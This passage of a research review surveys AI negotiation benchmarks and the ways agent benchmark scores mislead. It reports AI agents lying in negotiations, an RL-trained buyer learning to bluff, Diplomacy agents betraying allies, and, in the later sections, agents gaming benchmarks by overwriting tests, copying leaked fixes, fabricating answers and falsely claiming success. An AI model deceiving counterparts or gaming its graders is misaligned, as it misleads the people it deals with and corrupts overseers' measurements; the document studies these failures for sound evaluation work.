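In a scenario where a homeowner haggles with a contractor, φ was 0.47 and γ was −0.11. With these adjustments, if two agents were equally skilled, the one in the favored role would average 59% of the pie when speaking first and 64% when speaking second. The method also estimates how widely shares vary in each scenario. They vary about twice as much in the job negotiation as in the haggling, so the result of a single job negotiation is weaker evidence of skill. On runs left out of the fitting, the method's predictions were off by about 14 percentage points on average, compared with 17 for Elo.

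The ranking presumably ignores failed talks, because a share is undefined without a deal. An agent that loses deals by holding out too long might therefore not drop in the ranking. PieArena reports deal rates separately, and they range from 79% to 96.5%.

### GPT-5 against the students

| Scenario | Negotiations | GPT-5's share | Students' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a property | 68 | 60.3% | 39.7% |
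| Job offer with several issues | 40 | 46.2% | 53.8% |

GPT-5 clearly beat the students on price, but the students were always the sellers. In NegotiationArena's sale game, most buyers did better than sellers, so some of GPT-5's lead may come from being the buyer. In the job negotiation, roles were assigned at random, and GPT-5's share was not significantly different from half (p = 0.27). With only 40 negotiations, the test could easily have missed a modest advantage for either side.

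The students had just finished a semester-long course and received coaching on this type of problem, while GPT-5 used the special harness. The students are a tougher comparison than the general public, but they all came from one university and negotiated for course credit and a lottery prize rather than as professionals. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the best agents of late 2026 could do at least this well.

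### How often do agents lie?

Zhu and colleagues also had an LLM judge look for lies in the cross-play transcripts, and they checked its verdicts against human annotations.

| Model | Lie rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7% |
| Grok 3 | 16.1% |
| Grok 4 | 11.3% |

Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lying rate rose from 23% with several issues to 50% with price alone, and o4-mini's rose from 6% to 47%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over a price depends on claims nobody can check, such as a rival quote or an urgent deadline.

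Agents that lied more than their counterparts took a larger share of the value being divided, by about two percentage points for a typical difference in lying. Agents with a better reputation, as rated by another LLM judge, took about two points less. Every negotiation was a single encounter, so an agent could not lose a later deal because of a bad reputation. A benchmark with repeated dealings might reverse the result.

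### TERMS-Bench: a counterpart with known limits

When two language models bargain, the tester knows both sides' price limits but not how the opponent decides what to offer or accept. If the agent gets a bad price, it may have bargained badly or met an unusually stubborn opponent. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, which replaces the opponent with a program to separate these causes.

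The program has a secret price limit, a level of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). It never accepts an offer beyond its limit. It is more likely to accept a good offer when its urgency is high or the deadline is near. If it doesn't accept, it usually makes a counteroffer by moving part of the way from its last price toward its limit, with some random variation. For example, a seller with a limit of $100 that last asked for $130 and concedes 20% of the difference would now ask for $124. A language model then puts the decision into words but can't change it.

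Each agent plays 1,800 episodes, 100 for each combination of three situations and six types of counterpart. In one of the three situations there is no ZOPA, and the agent should leave without a deal. All agents face the same limits and the same random draws. For the episodes in which a deal is possible, the main score is:

surplus efficiency = agreement rate × average share of the surplus when there is an agreement

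| Agent | Agreement rate | Share given agreement | Surplus efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Fixed rule | 99.9% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.36 | 0.19 |

Reaching a deal no longer separates good negotiators from poor ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and Doubao both closed more than 99% of the possible deals, with Doubao slightly ahead. But if each bargained over the bicycle, with its pie of $40, Claude would keep about $28 per deal and Doubao about $21. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which uses the same measures for agents that run an online business, also found that every model settled at least 96% of its honest negotiations.

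The fixed rule in the table is a few lines of code that, with each offer, give up 30% of the remaining distance to the agent's own limit. It did twice as well as GPT-4o-mini. In 2025, *LLM Rationalis?* concluded that better models were not better negotiators. That no longer holds across generations, since all the 2026 models comfortably beat the fixed rule. However, Claude Opus 4.6 beat its successor, Claude Opus 4.7 (0.66).

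### Why useful hints made agents do worse

Some of the simulated counterparts hint at their stance through their tone, while others speak neutrally. All 13 models captured less surplus from the counterparts that gave hints than from the neutral ones, although a skilled negotiator should profit from the hints. The loss ranged from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and it was statistically clear for nine of the models. According to Zhang and colleagues, friendly words led agents to concede too much, and pressure made them bargain erratically.

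The researchers also told some agents what a perfect observer would have inferred about the counterpart. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the best possible strategy, and GPT-4o-mini did worse with the information than without it. The agents therefore have difficulty using knowledge about the counterpart as well as acquiring it.

The finding about hints may depend on the abstract setting. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with real products and their price histories from Amazon, the loss shrank for all 11 models, by a median of 0.04. An agent with information about a product's normal price has less reason to respond to a friendly tone.

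### A live opponent or a scripted one?

Liang and Xu show that a live opponent can strongly affect the score. They had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts in which the buyer knows more about demand than the seller. When the providers' best models faced one another, Google's Gemini kept 48% of the surplus as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen kept only 27%, so a mediocre buyer could look excellent against Qwen. When two providers' models switched roles as buyer and seller, the split changed by 7 to 18 percentage points.

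They also compared the agents with a calculated equilibrium, the strategies that perfectly rational players would follow. The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations but took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 at equilibrium. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest group never did.

| | Live model | Scripted counterpart |
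|---|---|---|
| Same behavior toward every agent | Only roughly, even with a fixed model | Yes |
| Best possible result | Usually unknown | Calculable |
| Responds to arguments | Yes | No |
| Gets harder as models improve | Yes, with newer opponents | No |

The main weakness of TERMS-Bench, shown in the third row, is that the formulas behind the counterpart's decisions use prices, timing and the counterpart's hidden traits, but not the agent's wording. The agent therefore can't gain anything by arguing well, and it isn't penalized for revealing its own limit, which a live opponent would exploit at once. TERMS-Bench also covers only price, so it can't test whether an agent creates value. It is better than PieArena for finding out why an agent gives money away on price, but PieArena is better for finding out whether the agent can persuade anyone or discover a good trade.

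### Training models to bargain

A price negotiation has a measurable result that developers can use as a training reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model as a buyer this way. Its reward was its share of the surplus if it made a deal, zero if it made no deal, and −1 if it offered more than its budget.

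At first the model made opening offers close to its budget. It soon learned to open very low, but sellers kept walking away. It then raised its opening offers, and more deals closed. In the last phase it lowered its offers again, but by then it had learned to keep the seller talking, so about 90% of the possible deals still closed. On new products its average reward was 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4 and 0.01 for the same model before training.

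One product had a list price of $70, and the buyer's budget was $56. The untrained model opened at $50 and went up to $56 on its second turn. The trained model opened at $10 and closed at $30 after telling the seller, "I can go no higher." That was false, since it had another $26 to spend. The reward depends only on the price and the rules, so this kind of training can teach a model to bluff.

The trained buyer's advantage was smaller against GPT-5.4, a stronger seller that it had not faced in training. The trained buyer reached a deal in 75% of these talks, and GPT-5.4 as a buyer did so in 91%. Liu and colleagues report 0.41 as both the trained buyer's reward and its share per deal, but both can't be right if the quarter of talks without a deal earned nothing. If 0.41 is the share per deal, the reward would be about 0.31, still well above the 0.17 that the same calculation gives for GPT-5.4.

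The balance between good terms and closed deals depends on the training method. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) first trained two small models to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then raised the deal rate again but reduced the gains in surplus. A model can do well on both measures, however. In the same paper's tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, the most successful model had the highest surplus share and deal rate. It opened far above its cost and then conceded in measured steps. The trained seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), which negotiates with several buyers at once, also did well on both, with an 82.8% deal rate and 70.0% of the surplus.

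It is less certain that such training produces a generally better negotiator. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained models of four sizes as sellers on contracts with seven to ten issues and tested each version in 1,152 negotiations. Scores run from 0 for the seller's worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and no deal scores −0.3. A trained model with 12 billion parameters scored 0.60, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 (0.52) and GPT-5.6 Terra (0.50). The same model scored 0.53 before this training, so the training accounts for most, but not all, of its lead.

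The results also depended on the test opponent. The smallest seller, trained with unusually large learning steps, improved on average, but much more against GPT-5.6 Terra than against Claude Sonnet 5. Its training partners had also been GPT models. After training, 92% of its messages contained stray fragments of the code it used to submit offers. When Tabacof and Joglekar tested the sellers on used-car sales, a kind of deal absent from their training, only two of eight trained versions were clearly better than the untrained models.

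## How is negotiation among many parties and in markets tested?

With three negotiators, two can make a deal and leave out the third. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl divide $100 by majority vote. If Ana and Ben agree on $50 each, Carl can offer Ana $60 and keep $40. Ben can then offer Carl $50. Some pair can improve on any division, so a grader has no stable answer to check against. If Ana has a veto, the other two must compete for her vote, and she can demand nearly everything.

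In a market, what a party can get elsewhere (its BATNA) depends on what rivals are offering and can change during the talks. A deal can also hurt people who have no part in it. When agents in Vending-Bench Arena fixed prices, the sellers gained at the expense of the simulated customers.

### Scoreable Games: six parties and two vetoes

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) turned a classroom exercise into a benchmark called Scoreable Games. In one version, a company called Eventix wants to build a sports zone on the Scottish coast. It negotiates with the Ministry of Culture and Sport, the local governor, a workers' union, neighboring cities that fear losing tourists, and an environmental group called the Green Alliance. The six parties have to settle five issues, each with three to five options, giving 720 possible deals.

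Each agent has a secret score sheet that gives points for every option, up to a total of 100. It also has a minimum total it can accept. It may talk about its priorities but not reveal the numbers. Eventix opens with its ideal deal. In each of the next 24 rounds, one agent makes private notes, then publicly supports an earlier deal or proposes a new one, so every agent speaks four times. Eventix then makes a final proposal, which passes if at least five of the six parties get their minimum. Eventix and the ministry must be among them, so each has a veto.

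Suppose Eventix proposes a £1.5 billion grant, a mix of onshore and offshore buildings, protection for local seals and whales, £200 million for the neighboring cities, and one union job for every non-union job.

| Party | Grant | Location | Environment | Compensation | Jobs | Total | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventix | 29 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 64 | 55 |
| Ministry | 26 | 11 | 20 | 15 | 4 | 76 | 65 |
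| Cities | 8 | 4 | 0 | 30 | 6 | 48 | 31 |
| Green Alliance | 0 | 22 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 47 | 50 |
| Governor | 30 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 62 | 30 |
| Union | 20 | 20 | 0 | 6 | 25 | 71 | 50 |

The deal passes, although the Green Alliance is three points short. If Eventix also promised to improve the environment, it would lose 7 points and the governor 8, but the ministry would gain 5 and the Green Alliance 30, and all six parties would accept. Abdelnabi and colleagues count only 55 passing deals out of 720, so a deal picked at random would pass about 8% of the time. Only 12 of the 55 satisfy everyone.

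### Which of two deals is better?

The success rate treats all passing deals alike. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, also used three measures of how good a deal is for the whole group. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the parties' scores, egalitarian welfare is the lowest score, and Nash welfare is the product of the scores.

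Deal X is the improved deal. Deal Y is the same except that the cities get only £100 million and the union gets two jobs for every non-union job.

| | Deal X | Deal Y |
|---|---|---|
| Eventix | 57 | 57 |
| Ministry | 81 | 76 |
| Cities | 48 | 35 |
| Green Alliance | 77 | 77 |
| Governor | 54 | 63 |
| Union | 71 | 83 |
| Utilitarian welfare | 388 | 391 |
| Egalitarian welfare | 48 | 35 |
| Nash welfare | 65.4 billion | 61.0 billion |

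Y has the higher sum, but X has the higher product and is better for the worst-off party. X's product is higher because moving from X to Y lowers the cities' score by a larger proportion (from 48 to 35) than it raises the union's (from 71 to 83).

The sum also depends on the scale of each score sheet. If the cities' sheet went up to 200 points instead of 100, with every option worth twice as much, X would win on the sum as well. The Nash ranking would stay the same, because both products would double. Measuring each party's surplus above its minimum can also change the result. Eventix would then be the worst-off party in both deals, with a surplus of 2, so the egalitarian measure would give a tie.

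### Greed and sabotage

In the original experiments, groups of GPT-4 agents reached a passing deal in 81% of games and a unanimous one in 33%. Groups of GPT-3.5 agents reached a passing deal in 20%. Smaller groups reached unanimous deals much more often, with three GPT-4 agents doing so in 90% of games. When GPT-3.5 played Eventix and GPT-4 played the other five parties, the share of games with a passing deal fell from 81% to 50%, largely because Eventix proposed deals below its own minimum.

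These cooperative agents were told to prefer any acceptable deal to none. Abdelnabi and colleagues also told some agents to be greedy, maximizing their own score while still aiming for a deal. An adversarial agent got its highest score if the talks failed. It was told to isolate one party by pushing for deals that this party would oppose and others might support. In some games the researchers chose the target, and in others the agent did.

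Carrasco Pollo and colleagues repeated these tests with two other models, running each condition 20 times.

| Condition | GPT-4, original | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| Environmental group greedy | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| Company greedy | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| Two supporters of the project greedy | 65% | 95% | 75% |
| Saboteur picks its target | 63% | 90% | 85% |
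| Saboteur has an assigned target | 58% | 70% | 85% |

As in the original, an agent told to be greedy got more for itself, and an agent that the saboteur was told to target got less. But these instructions did not reliably harm the group, as they had in the original. With GPT-4o mini, the group reached more deals under most kinds of greed and sabotage, and a rise from 55% to 95% is hard to explain by chance even with only 20 runs. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that a greedy agent may lead the others to make concessions earlier. However, a greedy company lowered the success rate of all three models, probably because only the company makes the final proposal.

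### What the reproductions found

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues were more critical of the benchmark as a way to compare models, because the ranking changed from game to game.

| Passing deals | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 55% | 80% | 85% |
| Game 1 | 35% | 25% | 80% |
| Game 2 | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| Game 3 | 55% | 0% | 80% |

Mistral-Small was the best of the three in Game 2 but never succeeded in Game 3. Success also depended on the prompt. In the original study, GPT-4's success rate ranged from 15% to 81% depending on which reasoning steps the prompt asked for. Abdelnabi and colleagues then tested the other models with the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4, which may have put those models at a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini later did best when the prompt asked for none of the extra reasoning steps.

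The reproduction also found bugs in the software. Agents were supposed to mark their public answers with a tag. If an agent omitted the tag, the program showed its private notes to everyone, and the grader counted this as leaking secrets. This caused most of the leaks in the reproduction's own runs. Another bug inflated the success rate by making the program grade the company's last readable proposal when its final one was unreadable.

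In an earlier reproduction, *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) conclude that the benchmark doesn't effectively measure communication or negotiation. They had the company's agent propose a deal without talking to anyone. With GPT-4o mini, this deal passed in nine of ten runs, compared with eight of ten when all six agents negotiated. The company's agent can guess much of what the others want from their names and the description of the issues. The other agents don't vote, since the program accepts for them whenever a deal meets their minimum. Talking may still help a group reach unanimity, which six Qwen agents did in three of ten runs and a single agent never did.

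Negotiating skill may not be necessary for unanimity either. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues wrote a simple program in which each party in turn changes the current deal, one randomly chosen issue at a time, until the deal meets that party's minimum. In Game 1, this program found a unanimous deal in 70% of runs, compared with 10% for GPT-4. The original game is also close to saturation, since two DeepSeek models from early 2025 found a passing deal in at least 90% of runs.

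### Auctions and larger markets

A sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid is one of the few markets with a known best strategy, which is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. Someone who values a painting at $100 but bids $80 doesn't lower the price they would pay if they win, and might lose to a bid of $90. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 of these auctions with each of two models. The item always went to the bidder who valued it most. One model bid its exact value every time, while the other did so only once, although its bids were usually close.

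Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) present AgenticPay in *From Chats to Markets*. It covers markets without such a formula, with 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental. A market can have one buyer and one seller, several buyers competing for one product, or many buyers and sellers. The agents look at product photos and negotiate a whole contract, including terms such as delivery time or the length of a lease, so they can increase the total value of a deal as well as bargain over how to split it.

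The score is based on each side's surplus as a share of the largest total surplus that any contract could create. If r_b and r_s are the buyer's and seller's shares and they agree in round t, then

score = 0.99^(t−1) × (20 + 80 × 4 × r_b × r_s)

Suppose the best possible contract would create a surplus of $1,000, but in round 5 the two sides agree on one that creates $600. The score is about 47 if each side gets $300, and about 35 if one gets $500 and the other $100. Only an immediate deal that creates the full $1,000 and splits it equally scores 100.

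Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best average, 42.3. The agents reached a deal in more than 90% of tasks, but their contracts created only 57–67% of the possible value on average.

| Model | One buyer, one seller | Larger markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 47.3 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.8 | 35.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.3 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 30.9 | 23.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 31.5 | 20.0 |
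| Average | 36.4 | 30.7 |

Liu and colleagues interpret the decline as weak reasoning about competition. The formula may explain part of it, because it gives equal splits higher scores and competition tends to produce unequal ones. When several sellers compete for one buyer, a skilled buyer should get most of the surplus. But a contract that creates all the possible value and gives the buyer 90% of it scores 49 at best. Liu and colleagues report consistent results with standard welfare measures, so the formula is probably not the whole explanation.

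*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents must also find businesses and ask them questions before they negotiate and pay. The researchers measure how much customers benefit and whether businesses can manipulate the agents. Models came close to the best possible result when the search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the number of options grew. They also strongly favored the first proposal they received, a bias that a test with one buyer and one seller can't reveal. This gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer.

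### A tournament with too few customers

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 tournament that tests whether skill in isolated negotiations carries over to a market. Nine negotiating programs compete in a simulated freight market, where shippers have goods to send and carriers have trucks. The programs include fixed rules, search methods and policies learned by trial and error, but no language models.

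Every shipper negotiates with every carrier at the same time, for up to 12 turns. A matching procedure then determines which of the agreed deals take effect, with shippers preferring the cheapest carrier and carriers the best-paying shipper. A carrier that has agreed on $2,000 with a shipper can therefore end up without a deal if a rival has agreed on $1,900 with the same shipper. A balanced market has nine programs on each side, while in the other two conditions one side has only seven.

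One carrier policy trained in isolated negotiations and earned a reward for every deal it closed, while a second trained against rival carriers and earned a reward only when it won the match.

| Carrier policy | Balanced | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone: matched | 62% | 84% | 16% |
| Trained alone: average margin | $90 | $142 | $41 |
| Trained against rivals: matched | 92% | 93% | 92% |
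| Trained against rivals: average margin | $29 | $36 | $36 |

When carriers were scarce, the first policy could hold out for high prices, and it earned more than any other program. When shippers were scarce, they chose cheaper rivals, so the first policy was rarely matched. Its few matches paid so well that it still earned slightly more on average than the second policy, which was nearly always matched but on poor terms. Ranking the two policies by match rate alone would therefore have put them in the wrong order. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues blame the second policy's poor terms on a flaw in its training, in which it had no information about how its other negotiations were going.

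They also tested nine language models in smaller markets. Against the two strongest programs there, the models lost 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. All nine were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, far weaker than the best agents of late 2026. One was matched only 2.5% of the time because its replies, when run on the researchers' computer, usually took longer than the 90-second limit. The researchers work for a company that develops automated freight negotiation.

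### Diplomacy: promises that nobody has to keep

Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe before the First World War, has no binding agreements, unlike the freight market, where an agreement is binding once the matching procedure confirms it. Seven players talk in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. An army usually can't defeat another without support, which often has to come from another player. Players therefore have to plan moves, win allies, judge whose promises to believe, and decide when to break their own.

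Meta's Cicero, from 2022, was the first AI system to play the full game of Diplomacy at a high human level. A planning program used the board and the conversation to predict the other players' moves and choose Cicero's own. A language model then wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 online games against 82 people, Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its opponents.

Cicero's success at Diplomacy is weaker evidence of negotiating skill than it seems. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues had people play about two dozen more games with Cicero. They found that it won mainly through better moves and was worse than people at persuasion and deception. It could still deceive, although Meta had tried to make it largely honest. In one game it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to protect England from that invasion.

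Cicero had trained on tens of thousands of human games, but *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy et al., 2025) introduced a harness that lets general-purpose language models play without special training. The agents keep private diaries, so testers can compare what an agent promised with what it was planning at the time. This helps distinguish a lie from a change of mind, if the diary reflects the agent's real plan. In one game, OpenAI's o3 persuaded Claude Opus 4 to join its coalition by promising a four-way draw, which the rules of that contest didn't allow. o3 then betrayed Claude and won.

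Ranking the models takes many games. With seven equally skilled players, each wins about 14% of the time. A tester would need at least 150 games to show reliably that an agent wins 20% of the time instead, and the result would still depend on the other six players.

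## When does a benchmark score mislead?

Luck can put a weaker Diplomacy player in first place when a benchmark runs too few games. Chance affects every agent benchmark to some degree. A score can also reflect the harness more than the model, or include credit for work the agent never did. Researchers have measured many of these errors, and some are larger than the score differences between adjacent entries on a leaderboard.

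### The harness

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) tried to test models under equal conditions by running nine models from 2025 on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. Before HAL, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of these models in the same harness.

Harnesses built for one benchmark usually beat a general-purpose harness. They did so in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The best harness can also depend on the model. On Online-Mind2Web, Claude models did better with Browser Use and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, so testing with only one of them would have favored one company's models.

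Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, measured this effect more systematically. They combined four general-purpose harnesses with four models from Chinese developers on six benchmarks, and ran every task four times. The table shows two of the models' average scores on 45 SWE-bench tasks and on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning when there is a lot of information to track.

| Harness | SWE-bench: DeepSeek V4 Flash | SWE-bench: MiniMax M3 | LOCA-Bench: DeepSeek V4 Flash | LOCA-Bench: MiniMax M3 |
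|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAgents | 31% | 31% | 21% | 24% |
| OpenCode | 32% | 63% | 31% | 21% |
| Pi CLI | 36% | 52% | 29% | 13% |
| Codex CLI | 36% | 31% | 51% | 87% |

DeepSeek scores slightly higher than MiniMax at repairing software when both use Codex CLI, but MiniMax scores almost twice as high as DeepSeek when both use OpenCode. Codex CLI gives MiniMax its worst result on one benchmark and its best on the other, so there is no single correct harness to standardize on. OpenCode was the best compromise across models.

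These swings are far larger than those on ShellBench, where changing the harness typically moved scores by about 8 points. ShellBench included stronger models and a narrower range of tasks, which may explain the difference. A harness can also lower scores without causing crashes. On one office benchmark, Kimi K2.7 scored 12 with Codex CLI and 70 with OpenCode, although every Codex CLI run ended normally and submitted something the grader could read.

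The amount of reasoning a model is set to do can also change its score. In HAL's tests, a higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The paper's abstract says that more reasoning reduced accuracy in most cases, which is too strong because the 21 include ties. If extra reasoning made no difference, about half of the comparisons would be lower by chance. The result therefore shows that these 2025 models didn't reliably benefit from more reasoning, but it doesn't show that more reasoning harmed them. On ARC-AGI-3, however, the setting greatly changed GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard harness.

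Paying more didn't reliably help either. On eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper model or a mix of cheaper ones did at least as well as the most expensive run, so that run wasn't a sensible choice at any budget.

HAL also used a language model to search the run logs and found faults that the scores didn't show. AssistantBench instructs agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes gave no answer even though it had found the right information. The benchmark also requires a blank reply when the agent has no answer, but the harness asked for a reply plus a separate mark of failure. Some agents explained why they couldn't answer, and the grader marked the explanation as a wrong answer.

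A harness from τ-bench's official repository had a more serious fault. It shows the agent a few worked examples, some of which were tasks from the test itself. The researchers noticed only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

### Faulty graders

Zhu and colleagues distinguish faulty tasks from faulty grading in their checklist for benchmark builders. The checklist includes the KernelBench and relu examples. A task is sound if agents with the ability being tested can solve it and agents without that ability cannot. Grading is sound if a pass shows that the agent solved the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven had faulty tasks, seven had faulty grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting of results.

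| Benchmark | Fault | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | An agent that does nothing passes tasks where the right response is to refuse | Such an agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can replace the test files | A cheating agent could score 100% |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers but not the size or memory layout of the data | 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader accepts irrelevant additions and some empty replies | 1.4–5.2 points too high |
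| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

GPT-4o scored 35% on τ-bench's airline tasks, which is less than an agent that did nothing would have scored. Testers can easily expose this kind of fault in a benchmark by running a do-nothing agent and publishing its score.

The SWE-Lancer figure is the score an agent could get by cheating, not one that any model got. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list and overwrite the files inside without the password, so it could replace each test with one that always passes.

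Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader only searched the database's log for the command `SLEEP`, so an agent could pass without making anything pause. This fault had inflated scores by 32.5 points.

### Unearned passes

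A pass is unearned if the grader accepts a run in which the agent didn't do the intended task. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues looked for unearned passes in 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks. They call an unearned pass a violation if the record shows that the agent knowingly used a trick that affected its grade.

In one SWE-bench Pro task, the agent searched the project's change history, found the official fix and displayed it. In a Terminal-Bench 2.1 task, the instructions revealed the first six characters of the correct answer. The agent made up a constant that gave a result starting with those characters, and the grader accepted it.

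The table shows the share of passed tasks that included a violation. For each company, it mostly covers tasks that all of that company's listed models passed.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% |

Counting violations as passes can reverse a ranking. On the same 70 SWE-bench Pro tasks, Claude Fable 5 passed 52 and its successor passed 36, but 39 of Claude Fable 5's passes were violations, compared with 4 of its successor's. Excluding violations, Claude Fable 5 passed 13 tasks (19%) and its successor passed 32 (46%). Claude Fable 5 could probably have solved some of the 39 tasks without a violation, so 19% is a minimum.

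The rates don't show how inclined each model is to cheat, because the runs differed in whether the agent could reach the change history or the internet. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the recent drop to better-behaved models. The samples are also small. GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 96 SWE-bench Pro tasks, which is still consistent with a true rate of almost 4%.

To fix such a task, the tester has to block every route to the information, not just the one an agent used. In one SWE-bench Pro task, a repair removed the change history, and the original trick no longer worked. But when agents tried the task afresh, one of seven found another copy of the hidden test. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend new runs after every repair, which also show whether the task is still solvable. In a robot-modeling task, three models had downloaded the answer. With the internet blocked, only one of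 nine new attempts passed.

A score can depend more on how testers count cheating than on anything else. In June, METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
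| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It usually counts the runs as failures, but that may understate what the model could do if it tried to solve the tasks properly. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that agents under evaluation had acted outside the test to learn how its scoring worked.

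### Checking recorded passes

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) applied four checks to runs that benchmarks had already recorded as passes. The runs came from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, with five agents on each benchmark.

| Reason a pass fails a check | Agents' Last Exam, 84 passes | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 180 passes |
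|---|---|---|
| Running the grader again doesn't confirm it | 34 | 24 |
| The answer can't be traced to real work | 31 | 19 |
| The agent made a serious false claim of success | 7 | 12 |
| The result changes over five runs | 20 | 68 |
| Passes that clear all four checks | 19 (23%) | 76 (42%) |

Some passes fail more than one check. The first two rows also include runs that the researchers couldn't assess, for example because the grader needed special hardware. Clear contradictions were less common but still frequent. On the gradable tasks of Agents' Last Exam, between 2 and 9 of each agent's passes became failures when the researchers ran the benchmark's own grader on the saved output.

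The 23% and 42% are therefore not the shares of passes that were genuine. The stability check is especially strict. If an agent legitimately solves a task in 90% of its runs, the chance that four more runs all succeed is 0.9^4, or 66%, so about a third of its recorded passes would fail this check.

The check for real work has the opposite weakness. It flags answers that appear in nothing the agent computed or read. When the researchers planted such answers in clean runs, the check flagged 36 of 38. But when a program in the run printed the planted answer, the check flagged only 2 of 45, so an agent that writes a script to print a made-up number would usually go undetected.

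### Chance

Even with a perfect grader, a score depends on which tasks happen to be in the test. If an agent passes a share p of n tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks. For an agent that passes 90% of them, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.09 / 66), or about 7 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many tasks.

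When two agents attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one passes and the other fails show which is better. Suppose agent A passes five tasks that B fails, and B passes one that A fails. On a benchmark of 66 tasks, A leads by 6 percentage points. But if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would still occur 22% of the time.

The same agent can also get different scores on the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran SWE-bench Verified ten times with each of twelve combinations of model, harness and settings, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. An improvement of two or three points based on a single run may therefore be luck.

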